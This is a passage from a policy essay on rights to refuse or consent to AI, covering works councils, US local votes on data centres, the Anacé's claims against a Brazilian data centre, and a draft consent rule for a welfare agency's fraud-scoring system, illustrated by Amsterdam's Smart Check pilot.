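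The actors' union went further in its video game agreement, which members ratified in July 2025 after a strike of almost 11 months. The agreement lets performers suspend their consent to new material being generated from their replicas during a strike. Without such a clause, a company could use strikers' replicas to continue production, which would weaken the union's main source of power.

Journalists at the news organisation Politico have obtained a weaker right. Their union contract required 60 days' notice of AI tools that would substantially affect their work, and a chance to bargain over them. In late 2025 an arbitrator ruled that Politico had broken the contract when it introduced two AI products. The journalists couldn't have vetoed either product, but they could enforce their right to notice without going on strike.

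Contract rights expire with the contract, while a works council's statutory rights continue until parliament changes them. The writers' and actors' 2023 agreements, for example, ran until May and June 2026, so both unions had to bargain over AI again within three years.

### Whether works councils block AI

There is little direct evidence on how co-determination affects the use of AI, and the best data predate generative AI. *Do German Works Councils Counter or Foster the Implementation of Digital Technologies?* (Genz, Bellmann and Matthes, 2019) combines a 2016 survey of German establishments with data on their employees. Establishments with a works council had less digital technology than comparable ones without. But where many employees did physically demanding work, councils were associated with more digital technology. This suggests that councils favour technologies that benefit the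 employees they represent. However, works councils weren't assigned at random, so other differences between the establishments may explain part of the result.

*From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) studied generative AI use among 28,007 European employees. It compared people in the same occupational group whose work AI could help with to a similar degree. Those who had a say in how their work was organised were more likely to use AI, as were those with a degree or workplace training. This is evidence against the idea that employee influence generally holds back AI use. However, the study measured everyday influence over work, not a legal right to refuse, and employers who give their staff more say may differ in other ways, such as being better managed.

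*AI-Augmented Human Resource Management?* (2026) draws on interviews and group discussions about German companies. Participants described co-determination as one of several factors that can help or hinder AI in personnel work. Requiring approval can bring employees' interests into a project, and a consultant to employee representatives said that the representatives often press for contract clauses blocking certain uses. But companies may play down a product's AI features to avoid scrutiny, or place functions outside the local works council's jurisdiction. Both are forms of the evasion seen in Colombia and Peru, where officials drew the affected area narrowly. The study can't show how common these tactics are.

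Effects on job quality are even less certain. Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues (2025) write in *Participatory AI* that when Scandinavian unions and researchers worked together on new workplace technology in the 1970s, workers' influence reduced resistance to change. That is plausible, but workers may resist less without their jobs getting better. A stronger test would compare similar workplaces with and without a council, measuring workload, autonomy, pay and errors before and after an AI system arrived.

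### Employers' objections

Employers object most to delay. In September 2026 the Confederation of German Employers' Associations, the BDA, complained that co-determination dangerously slows the introduction of new work equipment (Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Arbeitgeber*). It wants deadlines for agreement and, in especially urgent cases, wants employers to be allowed to decide provisionally without the council or the conciliation board. Its president, Rainer Dulger, argued that lost orders and delayed digitalisation cost jobs.

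Deadlines are a reasonable demand, and the French rules show that a short limit is workable. The urgency exception is harder to justify, because employers who decided for themselves what was urgent would have the same loophole as Detroit's police. Allowing a chair to authorise temporary use within days, while barring the data from appraisals, would deal with real emergencies with much less harm to employees. The union IG Metall rejected the employers' proposals (dpa-AFX, *IG Metall*, 2026). *DGB und BDA einigen sich bei KI-Papier nicht auf Mitbestimmung* (2026) reported that German unions and employers agreed in December on a joint position on AI's economic opportunities, but not on the role of co-determination.

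Works councils are also too rare to explain slow adoption across the German economy. Only 7% of establishments have one, according to figures from an employer-friendly institute that Ostfriesen-Zeitung cites. These establishments are mostly large, but their councils cover only one in three private-sector employees, down from one in two in 1996. This low coverage also seriously limits the protection councils offer, because most German employees have no one to exercise the consent right for them.

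French employers complain instead that they can't predict when they need to consult. CMS's *Déploiement de l'IA* argues that judges have been particularly willing to side with CSEs and have sometimes stretched the law to do so. The rulings leave some doubt about pilots and updates, but an employer can remove most of it by consulting early. That takes a month or two, and a court case can take far longer. In the first Nanterre case, 13 months passed between the company's presentation and the suspension.

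### Why a works council can use its veto

A works council is permanent, so it can learn from earlier negotiations and trade concessions across issues, while residents who oppose a city's cameras usually have to organise from scratch.

The Dutch Act also gives council members at least 60 paid hours a year to confer and consult others, plus paid time for meetings. Members who sit on no committee get at least five days of paid training a year. A company with 600 to 1,000 staff has a council of 13, so its members have at least 65 training days a year between them. The employer may not disadvantage members for serving on the council, which matters when they refuse something their own manager wants.

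Expert help makes it harder for a supplier to mislead a works council. A Dutch employer must pay for experts and lawsuits that the council reasonably needs, if the council tells it the cost in advance. A court can't order the council to pay the employer's legal costs. Since 2021, German law has treated an expert as necessary whenever a works council has to assess AI. The council must still agree with the employer on whom to hire and at what price, but it no longer has to prove that it needs help.

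Arbitration is probably the most important of these features because it makes a refusal tolerable for the employer while preserving its force. The employer can get a decision from someone else if the council is being unreasonable, but the system stays off in the meantime. Arbitration depends on a chair whom both sides trust and who understands the technology well enough to judge whether a log is necessary or merely convenient.

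## Data centres: local votes and Indigenous claims

Few members of the public have anything like a works council's power over software, but many can refuse the data centres that AI runs in. A data centre is a large building full of computers that store data and run programs, including AI models. It needs land, electricity and usually water for cooling. American local governments largely control what people may build in their area, and in many towns residents can also collect signatures to force a vote on a local law. Companies don't need this kind of permission to release a model, so an Ohio town that can turn away a billion-dollar data centre has no say over the models that would have run there.

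### The votes of 3 November 2026

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures about data centres. They chose the side that limited or opposed development in 40 of them, according to the Ballotpedia article *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review of certain developments, including data centres. Voters did not approve a data centre in any of the 41 contests.

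The table sorts Ballotpedia's 40 results by their legal effect.

| Result | Number | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| Full or partial ban | 17 | The town can't permit the data centres that the ban covers |
| Six-month moratorium | 3 | Development stops until the moratorium ends |
| Voter approval requirement | 2 | Projects above a set size need a public vote |
| Zoning rules or financial guarantees | 3 | Developers must meet extra conditions |
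| Rejected rezoning, land use or draft terms | 6 | A particular site or plan loses an approval |
| Advisory question | 9 | None |

News reports gave several different totals, and Montminy (2026), in *Data Centers on the Ballot*, explains most of the differences. Ballotpedia had found 38 measures by September and 41 by election day. Its total for the whole year is 50 in 13 states, because six towns voted earlier and three more votes were due in December. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, relied on a separate tracker, Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), whose list dates from mid-October and follows a different rule for what to include. Mahoney overstates the result in writing that voters everywhere except Harwood banned construction or halted all planned facilities, since nine of the votes had no legal force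 and several others only set conditions.

Sources also disagree on the number of outright bans in Ohio, which held 21 of the 41 votes. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists five, and Ballotpedia counts three. AIStockWire's *Eight Ohio Towns Voted to Ban Data Centers Above 25 Megawatts* (2026) lists two of Trapnell's five, Granville and Piqua, as partial bans, which leaves three. The 25-megawatt threshold is aimed at AI. A conventional data centre draws about 10 to 25 megawatts and a large one built for AI can draw 100 or more, according to International Energy Agency figures that the environmental news site Mongabay cites.

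Residents started most of these votes. Citizens' petitions put 31 of the 38 measures in Ballotpedia's September count on the ballot. Opponents tend to force a vote where they expect to win it, as they did with mines in Latin America, so we can't infer from the 40 results how a typical town would vote. However, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports an exit poll in which 76% of midterm voters said they would oppose a new data centre in their community. This suggests that most towns would refuse one if asked.

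Opposition may be weaker when a ban would stop an actual project. Of the eight partial bans in Ohio, the one in Granville, where nobody had proposed a data centre, passed by the widest margin, with 82% of the vote. The closest result, 61%, was in the city of Oregon, near Toledo, where voters were deciding on an actual proposal.

### What happened after each kind of vote

Oregon's ban stopped the project. The mayor had put the plan on hold until the vote, according to The Blade's *Oregon mayor puts data center plan on hold pending November vote* (2026). Within two days of losing the vote, the developer, Vantage Data Centers, said its plan would not go ahead "as proposed". A smaller version remains possible because the ban doesn't cover data centres of 25 megawatts or less.

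Other Ohio towns voted when projects were further along, and their bans may achieve less. Piqua had already signed development and utility agreements for Meta's planned $1 billion data centre before the vote, so it is unclear whether the ban applies. Voters there also removed three city commissioners who had backed the project, but this doesn't cancel the agreements (Ali, 2026, *Piqua voters reject data centers, recall city commissioners*). In Sunbury, the future of Amazon's planned data centre was uncertain in mid-November while the city worked out the legal effect of its ban (The Columbus Focal, 2026, *Sunbury Voters' Data Center Ban Leaves Amazon Project in Limbo*).

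A moratorium works like a suspensive right. It stops development for a fixed period, usually so that officials can write rules. Local governments in Ohio had imposed 125 moratoriums before November (Rogelberg (2026), in *Ohio already has 125 local data center moratoriums*). In Bloomington, Illinois, the council paused large data centres for six months in May. More than 100 residents then put an advisory question on the ballot about a lasting moratorium, and it won 77.5% of the vote. However, the city has drafted regulations for data centre developers, which suggests that it intends to allow some data centres once the pause ends.

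Janesville, Wisconsin, now requires a public vote on any development worth more than $450 million on the site of a former General Motors plant. A data centre project there had already failed, so the rule has yet to stop anything. In *Janesville Passes Referendum Limiting Data Centers, Part of National Wave*, Schulz (2026) reports that business groups complain the rule will deter every kind of investor from a site that has stood empty for two decades and needs a $30 million clean-up. They have a point, because the rule covers a car factory as well as a data centre. It might also miss a data centre built in stages of $400 million each. Grove City, Ohio, has a better trigger because its limits are closer to what worries the neighbours. According to Bonatesta, a project there needs a vote if it exceeds 50 acres, 20 megawatts of power or 500,000 gallons of water a day.

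Advisory votes leave the decision with officials. In Joliet, Illinois, nearly 80% of voters said that the city council should not approve data centres for AI. Days later, a planned data centre there was in doubt because of a court dispute between its developers and the electricity company ComEd, not because of the vote. The developers were refusing to pay ComEd $587 million in advance, which was meant to keep the project's costs off other customers' bills (Miller (2026), in *Voters overwhelmingly reject data centers in local referenda*). If the developers win or settle, the council can still lawfully ignore the vote. Four townships around Granite City, Illinois, also voted against data centres by large margins, but those votes do not ban them.

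An advisory vote can still frighten officials who face re-election, especially after Piqua. In August, 87% of voters in the village of Wrightstown, Wisconsin, opposed data centres after learning that local leaders had held early talks with a developer. No one had committed to anything, so the leaders could easily drop the idea.

### Lawsuits and pre-emption

Some opponents of local control have gone to court. In April, about two-thirds of voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, approved a measure giving voters more power over the financial incentives that the city offers developers. Business groups sued to block it. In Pataskala, Ohio, Aligned Data Centers asked a judge in September to review the council's rejection of its project. It is unclear how the new ban will affect that case.

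In September, the Ohio Supreme Court kept a measure restricting data centres off the ballot in Wilmington, and residents promised to try again (Shakur (2026), in *Ohio Supreme Court blocks Wilmington data center ballot measure*). In November, the city's voters rejected all four proposals to rezone land for data centres. The developers needed voters to approve the rezoning, so residents could refuse it without passing a law of their own.

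State pre-emption threatens these votes more than lawsuits over single measures do, because American towns get their powers from the state, which can usually take them back. In November 2014, voters in Denton, Texas, banned fracking. Six months later the state passed a law that removed most local control over drilling, and the city repealed its ban. In 2015 Ohio's Supreme Court ruled that state oil and gas law prevailed over a city's own drilling rules, which would give the Ohio legislature a precedent if it wanted to set aside the new data-centre bans. By early December 2026, state legislatures had had little time to respond to the votes on data centres.

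For now, most of the political pressure on states is to restrict data centres. In September, the governor of Texas, Greg Abbott, told the state's environmental regulator to halt data centre permits. He lost the election to Gina Hinojosa, who campaigned on a moratorium. The group Conserve Ohio wants to amend the state constitution to ban data centres above 25 megawatts. It says it has 130,000 of the roughly 413,000 signatures it needs for the 2027 ballot. The ban would also pre-empt local decisions, since a town that wanted a data centre's taxes and jobs could no longer accept one.

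### Whether refusals reduce building or move it

Refusals have stopped some very large projects. Three that the press reported within a week in the summer of 2026 come to $27.1 billion:

- Oregon's governor, Tina Kotek, cancelled the sale of 32 acres in Salem for a $5.1 billion data centre after public opposition (McNamara (2026), in *Oregon Cancels Land Sale for $5.1 Billion Salem Data Center*).
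- A company gave up a $10 billion proposal in Columbia County, Wisconsin, after a town chair insisted on a public process (Kertscher (2026), in *$10 Billion Data Center Proposal in Central Wisconsin Dropped*).
- DeForest, a village near Madison, Wisconsin, turned down a $12 billion project (Kertscher (2026), in *Why Madison Suburb of DeForest Shot Down $12 Billion Data Center Project*).

None of these required a referendum. In Columbia County, the prospect of openness alone was enough to stop the developer, so even a right to information can block a project that depends on secrecy.

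A total like this can't show how much less the industry builds, because a project that leaves one town may move to another and count as both a cancellation and a new investment. To measure the reduction, researchers would have to track each company's planned capacity from site to site. *Data Centers Power Wisconsin Construction Boom Despite Public Backlash* (Schulz, 2026) describes huge data centres going up in Mount Pleasant, Port Washington and Beaver Dam in the same months that other Wisconsin communities refused them. Developers can also easily avoid a city's ban by building just outside its limits. The new ban in Trenton, Ohio, doesn't apply to Amazon's 18-building site just outside the city.

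Scattered refusals mainly delay developers and move data centres elsewhere, while refusals almost everywhere would reduce the total built. Suppose a developer considers ten towns. If each has a 60% chance of refusing, independently of the others, the chance that all ten refuse is only 0.6%, and the developer will nearly always find a site. If each has a 95% chance of refusing, the chance that all ten refuse is about 60%. The November votes covered a few dozen places in a country with thousands of local governments, so they probably moved more building than they prevented.

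Statewide restrictions could change this. According to Stanciuc, Goldman Sachs estimates that the states likely to restrict data centres hold about 45% of planned American capacity. A developer can't avoid a statewide ban by moving to another city in that state, though it can still go to another state or country.

Developers may also change what they build. In late November a company proposed a data centre in Johnson Creek, Wisconsin, that it said would use far less power and water than the largest sites (Schulz, 2026, *Johnson Creek Weighs Smaller Data Center In Era Of Big Backlash*). A veto should encourage this kind of redesign, although the company may have had commercial reasons for a smaller project.

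If projects do move, they may end up in the places least able to refuse them. Mahoney writes that data centres are already more likely to be in communities of colour. In Memphis, Tennessee, Black-led groups have fought pollution and a lack of public oversight at a site owned by Elon Musk's company xAI. A petition drive needs a local government that allows such votes, as well as volunteers and legal advice, which well-off suburbs usually have more of. A national rule that gave every host community the same power to refuse would be fairer than the present mix of rules.

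### The Anacé and the TikTok data centre in Brazil

The Anacé, an Indigenous people in north-eastern Brazil, have tried to stop a data centre without a vote to rely on. Omnia is building the data centre in Caucaia, Ceará, and TikTok plans to use it. In 2025 the Anacé filed a complaint asking federal authorities to cancel the project. They said that it was on their land, that nobody had respected their right to consultation, and that officials had dismissed their concerns about water. Their leader, Roberto Anacé, told Mongabay that the project had also divided families and stirred up personal ambition.

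The right they claim comes from ILO Convention 169, which Brazil has ratified. In December 2025 FUNAI, the federal agency for Indigenous peoples, supported them by asking Ceará's environmental agency, Semace, to suspend the project's installation licence for lack of prior consultation, as Folha de São Paulo's *FUNAI requests suspension of TikTok data centre licence* (2025) reported.

The companies replied that they held a valid licence and had strictly followed environmental law and Semace's requirements. Even if they had, the government had a separate duty to consult. Semace asked only for a simplified environmental report instead of a deeper study, saying the rules had no category for data centres, and it didn't require a study of the effects on the neighbourhood. As in Cerrillos, where a rule change exempted Google's new data centre from assessment, the project avoided close examination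 because of how officials classified it.

Convention 169 protects land that a people traditionally occupies, whether or not the state has issued a title. Courts in Colombia and Peru have also required consultation about projects outside a people's official boundaries. Governments outside Brazil have treated land without an official title as if no Indigenous people had a claim to it, but that argument would be weak if Brazilian officials made it against the Anacé.

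FUNAI's request has not stopped the work. In June 2026, Omnia said construction was on schedule and the first operations would begin in 2027, according to fDi Intelligence's *TikTok’s massive data centre in Brazil raises concerns* (2026). Mongabay, reporting on a UN meeting that July, found no progress in the Anacé's case. Once the data centre is running, a ruling in their favour may bring them compensation rather than shut it down, as happened to the Sami herders at Fosen.

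Omnia says that the site will use less than 30 cubic metres of water a day at maximum demand. If so, it would use roughly one five-hundredth of what Google once planned to pump in Cerrillos, and the Anacé's concern about water would be much weaker. But the company is their only source for the figure. A proper consultation would have given them a chance to have it checked before construction began.

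### Indigenous governments with power over the site

Other Indigenous peoples have more control because they own part of a project or govern the land. In Alberta, Canada, the Woodland Cree First Nation has announced a 650-megawatt data centre that will be powered by a currently idle power plant. The First Nation holds 51% of the project, so it will share the profits and can probably influence how the site operates. In the United States, the Seminole Nation of Oklahoma, the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians and the Sault Ste. Marie Tribe of Chippewa Indians have passed moratoriums on data centres.

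These governments reached opposite decisions, but both kinds of decision show that they have real power. A people that can refuse a data centre can also hold out for majority ownership, while the Anacé depend on a state agency and the courts. However, a tribal moratorium, like an Ohio town's ban, doesn't stop a company from building just outside the boundary and drawing on the same rivers and power lines.

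At the July meeting of the UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, Indigenous leaders and others called for data centres to comply with free, prior and informed consent. Rochelle Diver of the International Indian Treaty Council went further and supported a moratorium. Others saw economic opportunities, provided that peoples consent first and take part throughout a project's life. In New Zealand, the Māori organisation Te Kāhui Raraunga has prepared guidance for tribal leaders on the effects of large data centres and what to consider before signing an agreement. Such guidance is inexpensive and may be useful even where a people has no legal veto, because developers often want a signed agreement anyway.

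### Local costs and distant benefits

The main objection to a local veto is that neighbours bear most of the harm from a data centre, while its benefits go to users all over the world, who have no vote in the town. The neighbours may therefore refuse a project that is worthwhile overall. For example, if a data centre benefits a million users by $30 each ($30 million) and harms 5,000 neighbours by $2,000 each ($10 million), the neighbours will vote against it even though the gains are three times the losses.

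In *Data Centres Need a Social License to Operate*, Verhulst and Chwalisz (2026) draw a different conclusion from the same imbalance. They argue that a project with global benefits and local burdens will struggle to seem legitimate unless the community gets more of the benefits and a part in the decision. A veto gives the developer a reason to offer both. If the developer earns $15 million from the users in the example, it can pay each neighbour $2,500 and still keep $2.5 million. The neighbours would then gain from accepting, and the users would get their service.

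Bargaining doesn't always work, as DeForest shows. According to Kertscher, no developer had offered such wide-ranging community investments and protections, and the village still said no. Perhaps the offer was worth less than the harm, or residents didn't believe the developer would keep its promises. Some may have objected to AI itself, in which case no money for parks or cleaner cooling would have changed their minds. A refusal on that ground is legitimate, but it makes bargaining pointless and the local veto much more obstructive.

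Verhulst and Chwalisz recommend citizens' assemblies on the siting of data centres, held early enough to shape the project. Chwalisz runs an organisation that promotes such assemblies. An assembly could find out which of these reasons applied in a place like DeForest, which a yes-or-no vote can't do. But the "social license" in the title is informal, and a company with a permit can lawfully build without that license. An assembly would do more for residents in a town that also had the power to refuse the project.

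A data centre can also harm people outside the town by raising electricity bills across a whole region, which the $587 million in Joliet was supposed to prevent. In Hoffman Estates, Illinois, a dispute over rezoning 186 acres had already raised the question of what say neighbouring communities should have by the time the developer withdrew its request (Dougherty (2026), in *Developer withdraws rezoning request for controversial data center in Hoffman Estates*). A town that accepts a data centre for the tax revenue may pass costs on to people who get none of that revenue. The local veto is best suited to noise, land and nearby pollution, while a state regulator is better placed to protect electricity customers, for example by making developers pay for new power lines in advance.

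### What the computers are used for

A veto over a site doesn't by itself give residents control over what the computers do. TikTok says its Brazilian data centre will serve only its own app in foreign markets and won't train AI. Even with a veto over the building, the Anacé could enforce that promise only if they had made it a condition of their consent and could inspect the site afterwards. Majority owners like the Woodland Cree might be able to turn away a customer, depending on their agreement with their partners, but a town that grants a building permit usually can't.

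A model can also run far from the people it affects. The police in an Ohio city that has banned data centres can still use facial recognition that runs on servers in another state, and the local welfare office can still score claimants for fraud risk. The people whom those systems misidentify or wrongly flag have no vote in the town where the servers are. If refusals became common enough to make computing scarce, its price would rise for everyone, including a hospital that uses AI to read scans, and the police and the welfare office might still pay it.

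## Writing a consent rule for an AI deployment and checking that it binds

An Ohio town can reject a data centre, but people whose benefits depend on a system run elsewhere need a consent rule that covers the system itself. In the invented case used here to draft one, a welfare agency pays benefits to 40,000 people and wants an AI system to score all of them for fraud. The system would flag 2,000 claimants a year and be wrong about 30% of them. Because the agency stops payments while it investigates, 600 honest people a year would lose their income for six weeks.

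Together they would miss 3,600 weekly payments a year, and if the benefit is €300 a week, each would go without €1,800. Harm this severe to people who can't use another office meets the earlier criteria for a veto with a narrow override.

But refusing the system doesn't guarantee fewer mistakes. If the agency's caseworkers already stop 2,000 people's payments a year and are wrong about half of them, the system would spare 400 honest people from losing their payments. Claimants need to know that figure before they refuse. Once they know it, they are well placed to choose between the two methods, because they bear the mistakes of both.

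### Smart Check in Amsterdam

Amsterdam tried something similar with Smart Check, an algorithm that flagged social assistance applications for further investigation. The city consulted its Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and others. In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop. It objected to risk factors such as year of birth, and to processing so much personal data to find a few irregularities, according to the city's account on openresearch.amsterdam.

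The city removed age and other variables but continued the project. *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Pulitzer Center, 2025), a joint investigation by three newsrooms, describes a pilot that began in April 2023 and ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model. The elected city council learned of the project only in March 2023, the month originally set for the pilot. In November 2023, the alderman responsible, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the pilot because the city couldn't rule out discrimination.

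The advice improved the model, and the city eventually reached the same conclusion as the council. But 20 months passed between the advice and the decision to stop, and nothing obliged the city to stop. A veto would have prevented the city from using the model on real applicants.

### Where engagement frameworks stop

Published frameworks for public engagement contain many clauses worth copying, but few let the affected public refuse a system. *Framework for Meaningful Engagement 2.0* (2025), by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), draws on more than 300 people and groups. Its account of meaningful engagement includes "the ability to refuse or dispute". Developers following it should also check whether anyone needs the system before they design it, and consider paying participants. However, the organisation that runs the engagement decides which suggestions to accept and only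 has to explain why it rejects the others. This is a reasoned reply in the earlier table of powers.

Amsterdam tested the framework on "scan bikes", which use image recognition in public spaces. A citizen panel asked for lights and recognisable stickers on the bikes, and the city added them. ECNL says that engagement should be able to end in "full discontinuation" when a developer can't mitigate the risks, but doesn't give participants the power to demand it. In a separate blueprint, ECNL suggests that civil society could veto features that threaten human rights, but the blueprint covers only AI tools for public participation, such as software that summarises consultation responses.

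*The urban right to AI* (Mushkani, 2026) proposes standing panels of 12 to 18 people for AI that cities use to assess and plan public space. A panel could block a project at the start if, for example, its charter didn't restrict how the city may use the system. Once the system is running, the panel mostly makes recommendations, and a council committee authorises high-impact uses. Mushkani warns of "hollow implementation", in which a city completes every assessment and workshop without changing anything. The design leaves enforcement systems to additional rules, and no city has yet tested it from purchase to shutdown.

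*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed veto clauses. It proposes letting universities block military uses of AI research. Its sample committee has eight members and can block a use with five votes. The committee has 30 days to decide, publishes written reasons and reviews each veto every year, and its decisions can be appealed to a board. The paper argues that affected communities should hold the veto directly, but its sample committee gives community representatives only two seats, so they would need votes from three other members to block a use.

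Bao and colleagues propose writing participation rights into contracts, procurement requirements or regulation, and giving affected groups authority over deployment thresholds. That authority could come close to a veto. For example, claimants who controlled the score at which an agency starts an investigation could set it so high that the system flagged almost nobody.

### A draft rule for the agency

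The rule should be in a statute, because a deployer can withdraw a promise. According to *Understanding the policy impact of Citizens’ Assemblies*, Gdańsk's president said the city would treat the recommendations of its 2016–17 citizens' assemblies as binding. But such a statement doesn't by itself bind a successor.

| Clause | Draft |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Any system that helps decide whose benefit the agency investigates, reduces or stops, including a pilot on real cases |
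| Holder | A board of 15, elected by everyone who received or applied for the benefit in the past year |
| Separate consent | A group of at least 1,000 whose honest members face more than twice the average risk of a wrongful flag votes separately |
| Timing | Before the agency signs a contract or uses the system on a real case |
| Information | Error rates for the system and for caseworkers, the data used, the cost and the alternatives |
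| Advice | Independent experts, whom the board chooses and the agency pays |
| Threshold | Eight of the 15 members must consent |
| Silence | No decision within six months counts as a refusal |
| Override | A tribunal, if the agency proves that the refusal would seriously harm others and no milder measure would prevent it |
| Remedy | A stopped payment that relied on an unapproved system is void |
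| Expiry | After two years, or earlier if an update changes who the system flags |

### When the agency has to ask

A rule that applies only to contracts would miss systems that an agency builds itself. Amsterdam's own staff developed Smart Check, so there was no purchase to refuse. The rule should also cover pilots, because a claimant who loses six weeks' income during a pilot loses as much as one who loses it later.

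Tests on old files don't affect anyone's payments, and without them nobody would know the error rates, so the agency should be free to run them before it asks for consent, provided it protects the data. Amsterdam also learned from such work that its caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. If a veto had ended all research in March 2022, the city might never have learned this.

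Testing on old files can't predict everything. Smart Check's first version was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The developers corrected this by giving some past cases more weight in training, and in tests the revised model wrongly flagged Dutch and non-Dutch applicants equally often. But in the live pilot, it was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women.

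The board therefore needs a second chance to stop the system after a pilot, but only on grounds agreed beforehand, so that it can't hold out for concessions. For example, the two sides could agree that the board's consent lapses if more than 20% of the pilot's flags are wrong.

### Who decides, and with what help

Service users already have a right of consent in Dutch care institutions, where client councils have both advice and consent rights. When parliament was considering the current law, BoZ (2018), which represents care providers, objected that the consent right was a veto. The law, like the one on works councils, requires only advice on some of the largest decisions, which according to Slingeland's *Wettekst Advies- en instemmingsrecht WMCZ 2018* include mergers, the budget and ending part of the care. A welfare law that copied this division would have to put fraud scoring on the consent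 list.

Even an elected board may neglect a minority of claimants. Suppose that 500 of the 600 wrongful flags fall on 5,000 people with irregular wages. One in ten of them would lose payments each year, compared with about one in 350 of the other 35,000. The majority could reasonably expect never to have a problem and accept the system in return for, say, a faster application process. The draft therefore gives such a group its own vote. The minimum size of 1,000 stops a few chance errors in a tiny group from triggering a vote.

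The board needs more detail than governments usually publish. According to the official register entry on algoritmes.overheid.nl, Smart Check used 15 data points and an employee checked each result. A board would also have to know how often the employee overruled the algorithm and how often both were wrong about the same case. Individual claimants want different information. Ceylan, a critic of Dutch welfare practice whom Kersing (2026) quotes, wants people to see every file, notification and note that the municipality has about them. The agency could grant this, with a short delay for notes on an open investigation.

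Independent advice matters because deployers evaluate their own systems, and a board without its own expert would have only the deployer's evaluation. Amsterdam reported that its model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, though the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The journalists, who obtained the model and the pilot data, report that it flagged more people than intended and was no better than caseworkers at finding the right people.

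The agency could give the board as much as it spends on outside advisers. In Amsterdam, where the consulting firm Deloitte had a €35,000 contract, the Participation Council would have received the same amount. The rule also needs a minimum, because an agency that used only its own staff would otherwise owe the board nothing.

### Silence and the override

The draft counts the board's silence as refusal, because if silence counted as consent, the agency would gain by sending the board 2,000 pages shortly before a holiday. Since this rule lets the board block a system without explaining itself, the agency can go to the tribunal as soon as the deadline passes. The six months should begin only when an independent official confirms that the information is complete. Sahoo and colleagues' 30 days would be too short for claimants, since Amsterdam's Participation Council took about six months and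 three meetings to reach its conclusion.

The tribunal shouldn't accept every financial loss as serious harm. If each of the 1,400 correct flags saves the agency €2,000, a refusal costs it €2.8 million a year. That is €70 for each of the 40,000 claimants, which is a real cost but small compared with six weeks without income. The agency would have a better case if it showed that organised fraudsters were using stolen identities to take other people's benefits and that ordinary checks couldn't catch them.

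The agency should rarely need the tribunal, because it can offer better terms. Finishing each investigation in two weeks would reduce missed payments from 3,600 a year to 1,200. Paying people until the investigation ends would eliminate missed payments, but it would cost up to €2.52 million a year in payments to the 1,400 people the system had flagged correctly, less whatever the agency recovered. If talks fail, a conciliation board like Germany's could impose one of these compromises, but a tribunal that can only allow or refuse the override could not.

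### Deployment without consent, and updates

If the agency ignores the rule, claimants shouldn't have to prove that the whole system violates their rights. In 2020 a Dutch court ruled that the legislation behind SyRI, a national system for detecting welfare fraud, breached the right to privacy. *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) found that the ruling's immediate effects were limited because it was confined to the circumstances of that case. People who object to a different system would have to argue a new case.

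Under the draft, a claimant only has to show that the agency used a score without consent. The agency must then resume the payment and pay the arrears. This remedy removes most of what the agency gains by ignoring the rule, whereas a large agency might be willing to pay a fixed fine. The agency could still stop payments to a fraudster if it had evidence that didn't come from the score.

Updates require a test that the agency can't easily avoid. Flagging the same number of people with the same error rate doesn't make a new version equivalent. If both versions flag 2,000 people but only 1,500 are the same, the update has put 500 claimants under suspicion whom the old version didn't flag. An auditor could run both versions on the same records and require new consent if more than 10% of the flags differ. Minor security fixes would pass this test within a day. Mushkani would also require a fresh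 review after a change of purpose or a cluster of complaints, which would catch problems that appear without any update.

### Testing a panel of 60

An election may attract few voters, so the agency might instead propose a panel of 60 randomly chosen claimants that can block the system with a two-thirds vote. How well this protects claimants depends on how many of them oppose the system.

Let *q* be the share of all claimants who oppose it. The panel blocks the system if at least 40 members are opposed. The probability of exactly *k* opponents on the panel is

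C(60, *k*) × *q*ᵏ × (1 − *q*)⁶⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(60, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people from 60. Adding up the results for every *k* from 40 to 60 gives the chance of a block. If claimants are evenly split, the chance of exactly 40 opponents is 0.36% and of exactly 41 is 0.18%, and all 21 results together come to 0.67%. For a simple majority, the sum starts at 31.

| Claimants who oppose the system | Chance of a block with 40 votes needed | Chance of a block with 31 votes needed |
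|---|---|---|
| 40% | under 0.1% | 4% |
| 50% | 0.7% | 45% |
| 60% | 18% | 93% |
| 70% | 76% | 99.9% |

The two-thirds rule almost never blocks a system that most claimants accept. But when 60% oppose the system, it still goes ahead about four times in five, and when 70% oppose it, it goes ahead about one time in four. A simple majority rule does much better in both cases. Its weakness is that it blocks the system only about half the time when claimants are evenly split, though either decision is then defensible.

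Requiring two-thirds to refuse the system would make sense if a mistaken refusal did far more harm than a mistaken deployment. For fraud scoring, the simple majority is better. The agency could instead require 40 votes to *approve* the system. If claimants were evenly split, the system would then go ahead less than 1% of the time. A law that says only "two-thirds" leaves open the most important question, which is whether those votes are needed to approve the system or to refuse it.

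The calculation assumes that the panel is a purely random sample, that everyone votes and that no one changes their mind during the discussions. None of these is safe:

- If opponents are twice as likely as supporters to accept an invitation, an evenly split population produces a panel that is on average two-thirds opposed. The chance of a block rises from under 1% to more than half.
- If six members are absent and the rule still requires 40 votes, the chance of a block when 70% are opposed falls from 76% to 31%. In effect, every absent member votes for the system.
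- If the evidence persuades one claimant in ten to switch from support to opposition, an evenly split group becomes 60% opposed and the chance of a block rises to 18%. This is a reason to deliberate, but it also gives the agency a motive to control the briefing.

### Signs that a veto is nominal

The quickest check is to ask who has to act on the day after a refusal. If the agency must go to a tribunal before it can switch the system on, the refusal has force. If claimants must go to court to keep it off, the veto may exist only on paper. Several other signs are visible before anyone refuses:

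- The agency signs the contract first. If leaving a €3 million contract costs €1.2 million, the agency will present that sum as a reason to override the refusal, although it created the cost itself.
- The deployer defines the emergency exception, as Detroit's police do. The draft has no such exception.
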